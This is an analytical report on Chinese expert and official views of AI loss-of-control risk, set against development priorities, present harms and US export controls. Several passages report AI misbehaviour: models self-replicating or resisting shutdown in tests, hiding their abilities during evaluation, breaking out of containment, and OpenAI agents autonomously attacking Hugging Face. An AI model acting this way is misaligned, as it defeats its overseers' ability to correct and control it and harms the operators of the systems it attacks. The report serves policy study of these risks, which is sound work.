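The Shanghai statement of July 2025 is the most important of the five for judging urgency because it described part of the danger as current. It said that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI notes that the earlier statements had described the risks as mostly in the future. The participants asked developers to give evidence that their models are safe and monitor them after release, countries to agree on verifiable red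 lines, and researchers to work on systems that are safe by design instead of adding protections later.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory soon published evidence on one of the Beijing lines. It put 21 language models into situations where copying themselves might look useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Like the shutdown tests that CAICT cites, these tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, but they add Chinese evidence to the American results.

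Two CAICT officials also signed the Shanghai statement, including Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's Artificial Intelligence Institute. Four months later, CAICT published the ranking that put loss of control over AGI in its second-lowest group. Wei may have seen no contradiction, since the statement doesn't rank loss of control above data leaks or cyberattacks. Still, his signature shows that a joint statement can tell us little about its signers' priorities.

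### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) has a broader group of Chinese participants and makes more modest demands. It sets out which research problems matter most, based on a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen sat on the 14-member steering committee, and the more than 100 contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei and ByteDance. They took part as individuals, so their names don't commit their employers, and they didn't sign a pledge.

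The report treats loss of control as a practical research problem. It describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as "now a major challenge to safety testing" and as an early warning of more serious problems. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, and the people in charge may struggle to understand how that supervision works. The contributors therefore prioritise tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways of checking AI supervisors. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and oversee its actions.

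None of this requires a company to stop anything. The contributors describe their report as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and they argue that competitors lose little or nothing by sharing such research. This probably helps explain why employees of large Chinese companies could take part. The report also covers loss of control alongside cyberattacks, child safety, mental health and the reliability of agents in business, without ranking these areas. The Chinese contributors supported more research on loss of control, a position that an expert who puts present harms first could also accept.

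### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Some foreign-policy specialists reach a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. Xiao Qian of CISS fears that one country's AI will malfunction and another country will mistake the malfunction for an attack, turning a technical accident into a strategic miscalculation. Xiao (2026) made part of this argument in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, published in March 2026 on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. She wrote that AI systems are opaque and change quickly, so governments find it hard to verify each other's intentions.

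She completed the argument in an essay for Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which CISS published in June. As AI becomes more autonomous, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from an unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and that uncertainty could itself be dangerous in a crisis. In September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) described how this might lead to conflict. If a system gave a false warning or took an unintended action in cyberspace, the other government, distrusting its rival and with little time or information, might assume hostility and retaliate.

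If an AI agent being tested by an American company broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators would see a skilled attack coming from American servers. They wouldn't see an operator giving orders, but they might not expect to, because a competent intelligence agency would hide that. The US government might truthfully deny involvement and still not be believed. The company might not yet know that its agent was responsible. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company didn't find that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

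This argument is better suited than Zeng's or Yao's to persuading officials who care mainly about security. It requires only a fairly capable agent, a bad relationship between two states and a shortage of time, all of which already exist. It also makes loss of control a problem of war and peace, which foreign ministries already work on. But in Xiao's case people could still switch the system off, and the disaster would come from how they responded, which is not the danger that worries Zeng. Better communication between governments could prevent this escalation, but it wouldn't help control a superintelligence.

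Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a leading national security think tank, raised both fears in an interview in autumn 2025. She warned that people could lose control of advanced AI that learns by itself, and that technological uncertainty could make great powers misjudge each other and drift into a confrontation they could not stop. In Concordia AI's summary, she treats these as separate risks and doesn't connect them as Xiao does. Li also sharply criticized American policy in the interview, so her warning about AI can't simply be an attempt to please Washington.

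Chinese military writers have had similar concerns. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites Chinese scholars who fear that militaries will deploy AI before testing it properly. A malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation", and unexpected behaviour could make the systems that control nuclear weapons less reliable. In May 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that states can easily miscalculate in cyberspace because AI leaves less time to respond and attackers are often anonymous. Its example was a "certain country" that uses cyber weapons against others, so it was mainly worried about deliberate attacks.

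### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

The London statement of April 2026 is the best evidence of these scientists' views on the most capable hacking models. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They expected people with very few resources to gain some of a state's cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought some damage was now likely. They did not name Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Chen Yixin later cited as a sign of automated cyber conflict, so the statement is evidence of a reaction to this kind of ability, but not necessarily to that model.

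Loss of control is much less prominent in the London statement than it was in the Shanghai statement nine months earlier. The London signatories call cyberattacks an "imminent threat" and say biological misuse is not far behind. Near the end, they mention loss of control among the future risks that the trouble in cybersecurity should warn people about. Yao signed both statements, and the difference may reflect the meetings' separate themes rather than a change in his view of the danger. But the most urgent part of the London statement is about people misusing AI, which also worries Chinese security officials.

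The statement could still help with loss of control. It asks governments and developers to set legally binding levels of hacking ability, instead of relying on promises, that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories consider delay especially important for open-weight models. An inspector given early access to test a model's hacking skills could also test whether it copies itself or resists shutdown.

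The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is closer to what Yao and Zeng fear, since no human attacker was directing OpenAI's agents. Among Chinese experts, Xiao has most clearly used it as an argument. She wrote in September that it showed how capable autonomous agents have become and why countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly. She also pointed out that an open-source model from Z.ai had helped contain the agents. But Xiao had made her argument about malfunctions before July, so the attack gave her an example of a risk she had already raised. Xi called for measures against loss of control three days before OpenAI's discovery, so he wasn't responding to it either.

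The third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, is better evidence of a wider change. MIRI quotes it as saying that AI "has demonstrated a self-accelerating trend" of learning and improving itself, and that the speed and direction of progress "may exceed human anticipation and control". The first edition described such dangers as future ones. The new one also lists disobedience and deception among model risks, and covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown, hiding their abilities in tests or breaking out of containment. These reports probably mattered more than any single incident, though some of the behaviour was known well before 2026.

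By July 2025, Chinese experts had begun to describe early signs of loss of control as a present problem. The events of 2026 made cyberattacks more urgent for them and gave people who already worried about autonomous AI a real case to cite. Yao, Zeng and Zheng haven't publicly said that Mythos Preview or the Hugging Face attack changed their minds.

### How many people hold this view?

Critics can fairly object that the same few people keep appearing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The published lists show about 25 signatories based in China across the first four IDAIS statements, of whom only Yao signed all four. Many have close ties abroad. Yao lived in the United States from 1967 to 2004, and Zhou Bowen spent more than ten years at IBM there. Organisers of a dialogue on extreme risks also tend to invite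 people who already take those risks seriously, so agreement among the guests is weak evidence of what other Chinese experts think.

Some of the arguments are also weak. Logogram, whose author sympathises with these scientists, describes parts of their work as vague and suggests that it may not have faced much tough debate. In the 2021 paper on AGI safety that Huang wrote with six colleagues, "consciousness" seems in one place to mean a useful ability to learn and in another a cause of dangerous escape from human control. An official who wanted to postpone action could find a reason in such a paper.

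Foreign connections don't make an argument wrong, though, and a small group can matter if it advises powerful people. Xue Lan advises the State Council, and Fu Ying was a vice minister. When Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for warning about AI's dangers, visited Shanghai in July 2025, he and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official account mentions that they discussed safety but doesn't specify which risks. Such meetings show that these experts have access to senior officials, but it is much harder to prove that they influence policy. The warning in TC260's third framework closely resembles Zheng's from the year before, but many people were saying the same thing by then.

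Some experts outside the dialogues have also started to discuss extreme risks. In 2025, the lead drafters of two expert proposals for a Chinese AI law and co-authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek published an article in *Science* on Chinese AI regulation. They recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, though their main example of an extreme risk was people misusing open-source AI. Concordia AI reported that a senior legal scholar went further later that year, arguing that the central government should have the authority to pause the development or deployment of AI systems that pose existential risks.

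## Why do other Chinese experts put economic development and present harms first?

Many Chinese legal scholars worry more about holding Chinese AI back than about losing control of AI. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a symposium in a Beihang University journal in which eight researchers discussed what a Chinese AI law should contain. Two of them, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue, complained that risk prevention had become the standard approach in their field and that scholars often overlooked promoting innovation, which the two believed should be the law's first goal.

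People who put development or present harms first tend to mix four arguments:

1. Failing to develop AI is itself a danger to the country.
2. A country that is behind shouldn't bind itself before it catches up.
3. Officials can observe present harms, so they can govern them.
4. AGI is far away, or won't come from today's language models.

These arguments don't depend on each other. An expert could expect AGI within five years and still think that falling behind is the greater danger, or could want strict rules on deepfakes while thinking AGI is impossible.

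### Falling behind as a security risk

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote in the symposium that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). The last two characters, *anquan*, mean both "security" and "safety", so the phrase also describes a lack of development as a lack of safety. She took it from Premier Li Qiang, who had used it with German business representatives in June 2023 and was probably thinking more about trade than about AI.

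The argument has three premises: a country's security depends partly on its economic and technological strength, AI will largely determine that strength, and safety rules slow AI down. Chinese security specialists accept the first premise. According to a summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), an essay from CICIR, the security think tank where Li Yan works, lists developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks to national security, along with deepfakes and cyberattacks. Yang Jianjun, another contributor to the symposium, adds that AI helps the state predict natural disasters and fight terrorism.

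China's economic situation supports the second premise. In Arcesati and Creemers' *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati finds that Beijing expects AI's greatest benefits to come from upgrading manufacturing. China has also recently seen that strict rules can do economic harm. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* summarises research on the government's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, which had strong repercussions in the market. The economy slumped in early 2023, as regulators were deciding how to handle chatbots, and the government wanted to restore confidence.

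Chinese critics mostly dispute the third premise. Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's top seven leaders, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) similarly argued that controlling safety risks keeps development steady and doesn't hinder it. Even the CICIR essay, which treats slow development as dangerous, rejects "development first, governance later" as untenable.

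Safety measures sometimes slow development, though Ding's comparison suggests they don't. A six-week safety test, for example, may delay a release by six weeks. Zeng Yi is more willing to accept such delays; China Daily headlined his interview on superintelligence "Better slow than sorry". A long pause in training could do real economic damage, but telling a regulator that a model has copied itself would take an afternoon. The danger of falling behind is therefore a strong argument against a pause, but not against this kind of reporting.

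Zhang doesn't use it to oppose all rules either. She wants a law that lightens most companies' duties and exempts scientific research and free open-source AI. But she would place stricter duties on "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain capability level, and have the government prepare emergency plans for risks nobody can foresee.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The AI Plus programme, which the State Council issued in August 2025, turns the case for development into policy. CSET's English translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), describes it as a policy for adopting AI across virtually every industry and part of society by 2035. Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025) lists its six priority areas: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government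 and global cooperation.

The targets measure how widely AI is used, and neither requires anyone to build AGI. SESEC gives them as more than 70% adoption of AI applications such as intelligent devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be a main source of growth. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) describes the same figures as adoption of "smart terminals". If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could reach 70% without AI doing much of the country's work.

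The AI Plus policy discusses safety in more general terms. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, the State Council wants progress on AI legislation, better security assessments and flexible rules that vary with the level of risk. It also tells officials to assess the risks AI applications pose to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that can create jobs. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a follow-up plan for factories, likewise includes a precise target of 1,000 model enterprises, but on safety it mentions only stronger "governance capabilities".

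In its recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the party also calls for carrying out AI Plus in full and using AI in every industry. It recommends better AI laws and ethical rules, and a response to the effects of new technology on employment. The plan therefore covers jobs and safety, but as conditions on its main aim of spreading AI.

Local officials also have incentives to put economic development and present harms first. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor who helps a factory adopt AI may do well on innovation but badly on jobs, so employment matters to her even if she never thinks about AI policy. She gets no credit for preparing for the risk of losing control of AI, although a serious accident would hurt her record on stability.

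The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan mentioned only legislation for the "sound development of AI" (Geopolitechs, 2025). Zhang Linghan denied that this was a downgrade, pointing out that the government had dropped other bills from its yearly plans and passed them later. She may be right about the procedure, but development is the stated aim in the new wording, and safety is only implied by the word "sound".

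### Should a country that is behind bind itself?

A person familiar with the thinking of Chinese regulators told the Financial Times in September 2026 that strict controls do not currently serve the national interest because China is still catching up (Olcott and colleagues). This reason for leniency should disappear if China catches up, unlike the argument that slow development is dangerous, which would also apply to a country in the lead.

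Cheng Ying, an engineer at CAICT, made this case in the most detail in the 2024 symposium. She and Zhang Linghan both describe China as a leading pursuer, ahead of most countries but behind the United States. Cheng feared that applying the same rules to all AI would further slow China's efforts to catch up. She pointed out that even the United States required disclosure only from developers of models more capable than GPT-4, under an order that Trump has since revoked. She also cited research showing that small Chinese companies knew little about the existing rules, so treating every company alike would favour the big ones. She proposed concentrating regulation on high-risk uses and foundation models, which is compatible with strict rules for the most advanced systems.

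Researchers at Alibaba and Tencent made a related argument in March 2025, warning that overregulation could stifle open-source innovation, though they also acknowledged its risks, including weapons misuse and loss of control. The Alibaba researchers proposed judging an open release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing closed models. This test is likely to be lenient on a company that is behind, because others have already built more capable models.

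The argument's best support is the assumption that Americans will reach AGI first. If an American company is going to build the first uncontrollable system, Chinese restraint won't prevent it and may only leave China weaker when it happens. But a Chinese model doesn't have to be the world's best to be dangerous. Suppose an American company limits a model with strong hacking skills to registered users, and a Chinese company publishes the weights of an equally capable model eight months later. That release would make the skills available to everyone the American company would have turned away, even though it doesn't extend what AI can do.

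It is also unclear when China would count as having caught up. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock in the summer of 2026 at how close Kimi K3 had come to the best American models, yet the person close to regulators still called China a follower that September. Without a test for when the exemption ends, it could last indefinitely. American developers also have a reason to wait, because they fear China will overtake them if they slow down. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that month, he also wanted measures to preserve the American lead. If both countries insist on improving their positions first, neither will accept limits.

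Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a specialist in Chinese law who was then at the University of Hong Kong, accepts that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But she warns that regulation could then lag behind the technology, leading to accidents and even disasters, whose damage might outlast the advantage.

Other critics are from industry. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, said in China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) that China needed to focus more on security while it was catching up, even though he had just seen from OpenAI's video generator Sora how far behind China was. He sells security products, so he also had a commercial interest in this position. A year later, in China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025), he asked regulators to tolerate some hallucinations because developing large models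 was vital. Zhou seems to want leniency about ordinary mistakes and more care about security. The remark about "strict controls" omits this distinction.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-founder of IDAIS, said in March 2024 that the risks were still manageable but would rise quickly once AI spread to physical and biological systems. Yicai reported that he wanted scientists and companies to "simultaneously develop and govern" and to spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. Earlier that month, the IDAIS statement in Beijing had asked for a third of research budgets. A company trying to catch up would find 10% easier to accept.

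### Harms that regulators can see

Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) gives the clearest account of why present harms come first in China's AI rules. She writes that the rules respond to "concrete and observable risks" and not to hypothetical future ones. Officials wait until a use of AI causes a recognisable problem, regulate that use, and build the next rule on the last. They regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, then deepfakes, then generative AI in 2023. A labelling requirement for deepfakes became the basis for the wider labelling rules of 2025.

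The premise is that regulators write better rules when they have seen the problem. Human-like AI companions are a good example. The University of Cologne cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI, and a similar share said they would rather chat with AI than with real people. Officials could repeat that survey in two years to see whether the new rules for companions have helped, but they can't test rules for superintelligence this way because it doesn't exist yet.

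Rules against present harms are also easier to enforce. In June 2025 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced action against AI services that had ignored orders to fix their problems. One website had cloned a user's voice without consent, and another let people generate guides to exposing private information. Three companies had put services back online without approval. Inspectors could confirm all this by visiting the websites.

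China's legislators have heard similar examples. Geopolitechs' *China's top lawmakers had a lecture on AI* describes a lecture that illustrated AI's risks with a digital copy of a South Korean presidential candidate and a forged video of Ukraine's president announcing surrender. Such cases are much easier to explain to a non-specialist than a model that behaves well only during tests.

But learning from problems after they appear works only if people can still respond after the first serious case. Officials can learn how to write a labelling rule from a wave of forged videos, even if the videos do a lot of damage. The scientists who worry about superintelligence think its first serious failure might leave nobody able to regulate afterwards. Zhang recognises part of this difficulty when she writes that general-purpose models can create risks unpredictably in many fields. Her emergency plans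 for unforeseeable risks would be an exception to the method she describes.

Loss of control has also become easier to observe. In 2024, Zhao and Zhou wrote that the risks of AI were becoming stable and that even Sora and Claude had not produced effects far beyond what lawmakers had imagined. AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face on their own initiative, which few lawmakers had imagined. By Zhang's standard, that attack and the tests in which models resisted shutdown are concrete enough to regulate.

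Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, has a different reason to doubt that existential risk should come first. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) argues that a threat to everyone's survival hasn't united the world's governments because countries and companies define AI risk in ways that suit them. Nuclear weapons have a measurable blast and fallout, but nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover. She writes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

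Officials have interests in present harms too, so Dong's argument doesn't show that these harms are more important. A government that wants to control political speech benefits when people treat harmful content as the main danger of AI. Dong also applies her argument to China, which she says is challenging Western dominance when it calls safety a "global public good". She still considers technical research, emergency plans and practical safeguards essential, however people define the risks.

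### Jobs and access for poorer countries

Some near-term concerns would exist even if China and the United States were on good terms. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025 that his government was very concerned about AI's disruptive social, cultural and political effects. Kulacki (2025) describes the talk, without naming the speaker, in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Xiao counts jobs, retraining and education among AI's systemic risks, and finds that both countries are increasingly worried about protecting children.

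Spreading AI through every industry will put some people out of work, which complicates the case for development. An ageing country may need fewer workers in some jobs, but a 45-year-old accountant can't easily become a nurse. Job losses are hard to predict, as CAICT acknowledges, but officials can track unemployment and change course when it rises. A bad forecast about jobs is therefore easier to correct than one about loss of control.

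When Chinese officials speak to developing countries, their main concern is access to AI. For a country with few engineers and little computing power, getting access to AI is a more immediate problem than controlling it. Ding said in his 2025 speech that AI must not become a "game for the rich". In July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Brazil, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Shanghai-based organization focuses on training and infrastructure.

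Governments outside China also raise this concern. The UN's first global dialogue on AI governance, which opened in Geneva ten days before the signing, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin reports that governments prioritised building capacity, while most non-governmental groups ranked safety first. He also thinks that Beijing intends WAICO partly to compete with existing institutions, which would give Chinese officials a strategic reason to emphasise access, though poor countries may still need the help.

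Access and safety can conflict when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. A hospital in Laos can then run the model cheaply and adapt it to the local language, but the company can't withdraw the model if it proves unsafe. Chinese advisers who care about access therefore have a reason to oppose limits on open models, apart from any rivalry with Washington or doubts about AGI.

### Is AGI far away?

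Some AGI sceptics think current methods will lead to AGI, but slowly, while others think they never will. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is a prominent member of the second group. He compares large language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard, and wants AI to be more like a crow, which can work out a new problem from very few examples. Zhu is trying to build AGI by another route, so he doesn't consider it impossible or unimportant.

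An undated presentation from Tsinghua AIR, the university's institute for AI industry research, is closer to the first. Its author wrote after the launch of ChatGPT that real AGI might take ten or even twenty years, mainly because AI was far less efficient than the human brain. A brain has 86 billion neurons, weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and runs on 20 watts. The models of the time were so expensive that some companies lost more money the more people used them. The author concluded that AI needed new algorithms.

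Inefficiency is a reason to expect high costs, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible. Aeroplanes use far more energy than birds and still fly. The same presentation describes models that were becoming agents, able to plan tasks, write code, use tools and work on their own next version. An agent doesn't have to match people at everything before it can do something its operator can't stop, so loss of control could be near even if AGI is distant.

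The sceptics' policy conclusion follows only if it is also safe to put off preparation. Huang Tiejun doesn't think that is safe, though his forecast is almost as cautious as the Tsinghua one. CAICT considers loss of control unlikely soon but still wants to monitor the risk.

The expert who spoke in Tokyo made a narrower claim, that there was some interest in AGI in China but it wasn't driving party policy or most investment, because companies needed products that would bring in money soon. This fits the AI Plus targets. But what the government and companies are doing doesn't show when AGI will arrive, and a government that ignored AGI for sound commercial reasons could still be surprised by it.

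No well-known Chinese sceptic seems to have publicly abandoned a forecast that AGI is far off since 2025. The clearer change is in what other people are willing to discuss. Paul Triolo, who attended the World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026, found that Chinese thinking about safety had changed considerably by July 2026. This is only indirect evidence that scepticism is declining, because someone can become more worried about AI agents without expecting AGI any sooner.

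Leaders of two of the most important Chinese developers have begun to talk more openly about AGI. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had both recently discussed it in public, emphasising long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She quoted neither of them, and she was arguing for talks with Washington, so she had reason to stress what Chinese and American developers had in common. Liang and Tang could also take AGI seriously and still expect Americans to develop it first.

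They may also mean something more modest by AGI than many Americans do. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek is adding images and other kinds of data to its models because it considers this a prerequisite for AGI. A system that could do most human work would have access to many companies' money, code and machinery, and it could be difficult to control even if it were neither conscious nor vastly more intelligent than people.

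## How do US export controls affect Chinese views of AI safety?

Chinese laboratories need many advanced chips to build AGI, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China through export controls. Chinese experts say the controls make American safety proposals harder to trust. It is much less clear whether the controls have changed how dangerous these experts think advanced AI is.

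### The controls since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's first rule covered the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Most of the later rules closed gaps in the first.

| Date | What the United States restricted | Beijing's reply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and American help with production | A complaint to the World Trade Organization |
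| October 2023 | Slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first rule | A protest from the commerce ministry |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more equipment | A ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, later suspended |
| January 2025 | Advanced chips for most of the world, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which Washington never enforced | A protest from the commerce ministry |
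| November 2026 | Chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Opposition from two ministries and a threat of countermeasures |

Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, but let them resume a few months later. The CAC then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, so Beijing doesn't welcome every relaxation. In January 2026 the Trump administration moved to allow sales of the more powerful H200. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Nvidia still offered its newer Blackwell chips only to customers in the United States and allied countries.

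The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could still pay a data centre in Malaysia, for example, to use them over the internet. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates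 this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses to train a model. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre later starts serving Chinese customers on that scale.

US export controls could affect how Chinese experts rank AI risks in three ways. They could make American warnings about losing control of AI look like an excuse for holding China back. They could leave Chinese laboratories so short of chips that catching up takes computing power and attention away from safety. And they could lead Chinese officials to use safety talks as leverage, refusing to hold them until Washington relaxes the controls.

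### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

An essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew this suspicion most clearly because it called for both a slowdown and restrictions on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has increasingly been helping to build its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did little damage there, but he worries that in six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

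Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He wants each leading developer to give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He isn't asking them to stop training models. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

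In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that he wanted action against smuggling and remote use of data centres outside China, and a crackdown on distillation. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei has long argued that if careful companies don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments may get it first. According to TRT Haber's Turkish-language report *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, he told CBS News that the hardest dilemma in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down.

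The two halves of the plan depend on each other because a country can slow down without being overtaken only for about as long as its lead lasts. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist who wrote a book about the AI company DeepMind, told The Wire China in May 2026 that Chinese developers were six months behind. If that is right, and American companies take an extra year to reach a dangerous level of capability, Chinese companies working at their usual speed will reach it six months before them. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, so he needs either a longer American lead or Chinese companies to slow down as well. He expected the restrictions, if Washington carried them out well, to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

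To Beijing, the longer lead looks like a way for the United States to do without China's agreement. Amodei does want that agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he repeats the call for coordination with China and welcomes a new hotline for reporting AI incidents (Amodei, 2026). But he also wants the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls" in the meantime. He doesn't offer China any chips in return for coordinating, so its main reason to coordinate would be its own fear of an accident.

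### Why Chinese experts were disappointed

Xiao Qian of CISS, also vice dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese experts were deeply worried and disappointed. She said that people who work on AI safety in China want to manage frontier risks together with the United States, but that the essay made the room for cooperation seem smaller than they had expected. She thought linking the subject to national security made cooperation even harder. Her complaint makes sense only if she shares much of Amodei's worry about frontier AI, since someone who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI would not have hoped to cooperate on it.

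Xiao was harsher in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times. She attributed the essay to Anthropic's business interests, arguing that Chinese open-source models compete with the company on cost, performance and popularity with developers, so Amodei wants to protect his advantage by limiting Chinese access to American technology. Xiao may have been sincere both times. But the second statement clearly suited Global Times, and readers who saw only that one would not learn that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with Americans.

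Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the same newspaper that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Rivals can compete over some things and cooperate on others, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. But a Chinese official would have trouble recommending Amodei's plan, which would have China accept limits on its fastest progress and also stay further behind.

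China's foreign ministry called the approach in Amodei's essay fearmongering, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily's comment that a global safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global". That comment is a little unfair, because Amodei's proposal starts with companies in democratic countries but includes China at the global stage. Chinese critics also tended to treat Anthropic and Washington as one party, although Donald Trump rejected the slowdown two days after the essay appeared, calling efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

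Later events made the Chinese suspicion easier to understand, because the United States largely adopted the restrictions on China without the restraint at home. Nine weeks after Amodei asked for limits on the use of overseas data centres, Washington imposed them by law. His essay may not have caused the November rule, which lawyers described as long-awaited. The embedded evaluators he wanted rest on voluntary commitments, and no American law requires companies to slow down.

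### Does the suspicion change how experts see the risk?

Well before the September argument, Xiao argued in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race makes speed the priority, which makes companies and governments less open and makes sharing information a political matter. Distrust then leads policymakers to see even precautions as strategic moves. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published the day before the May summit in Beijing, Xiao (2026) describes export controls as part of an American shift towards strategic competition. She warns that cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult if each side sees every advance as the other's loss.

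Both essays are arguments by an advocate of more talks, and neither includes data or an example of a specific control changing an expert's mind. They are good evidence of what one well-placed specialist believes about the controls, but they can't show that the controls caused the distrust, which also has older sources, such as Taiwan and the trade war.

The reaction to Amodei's essay is also hard to attribute to export controls. He called China autocratic and described its success as a grave danger, so Chinese readers might have rejected the essay even without the passages on chips. The International Dialogues on AI Safety offer a better comparison. Chinese scientists have signed their statements alongside Western scientists since 2023, with the export controls in force throughout. They were willing to endorse strict red lines when the proposal didn't come with measures against China. The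 comparison is rough because the participants were unusually interested in AI safety, but it suggests that a safety proposal loses support in China mainly when its author attaches export controls to it.

Some Americans openly link export controls to AI safety. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes chip controls among the policies that safety advocates have pursued. Some supporters of American AI safety therefore accept Chinese critics' claim that it involves holding China back, though they would say the purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

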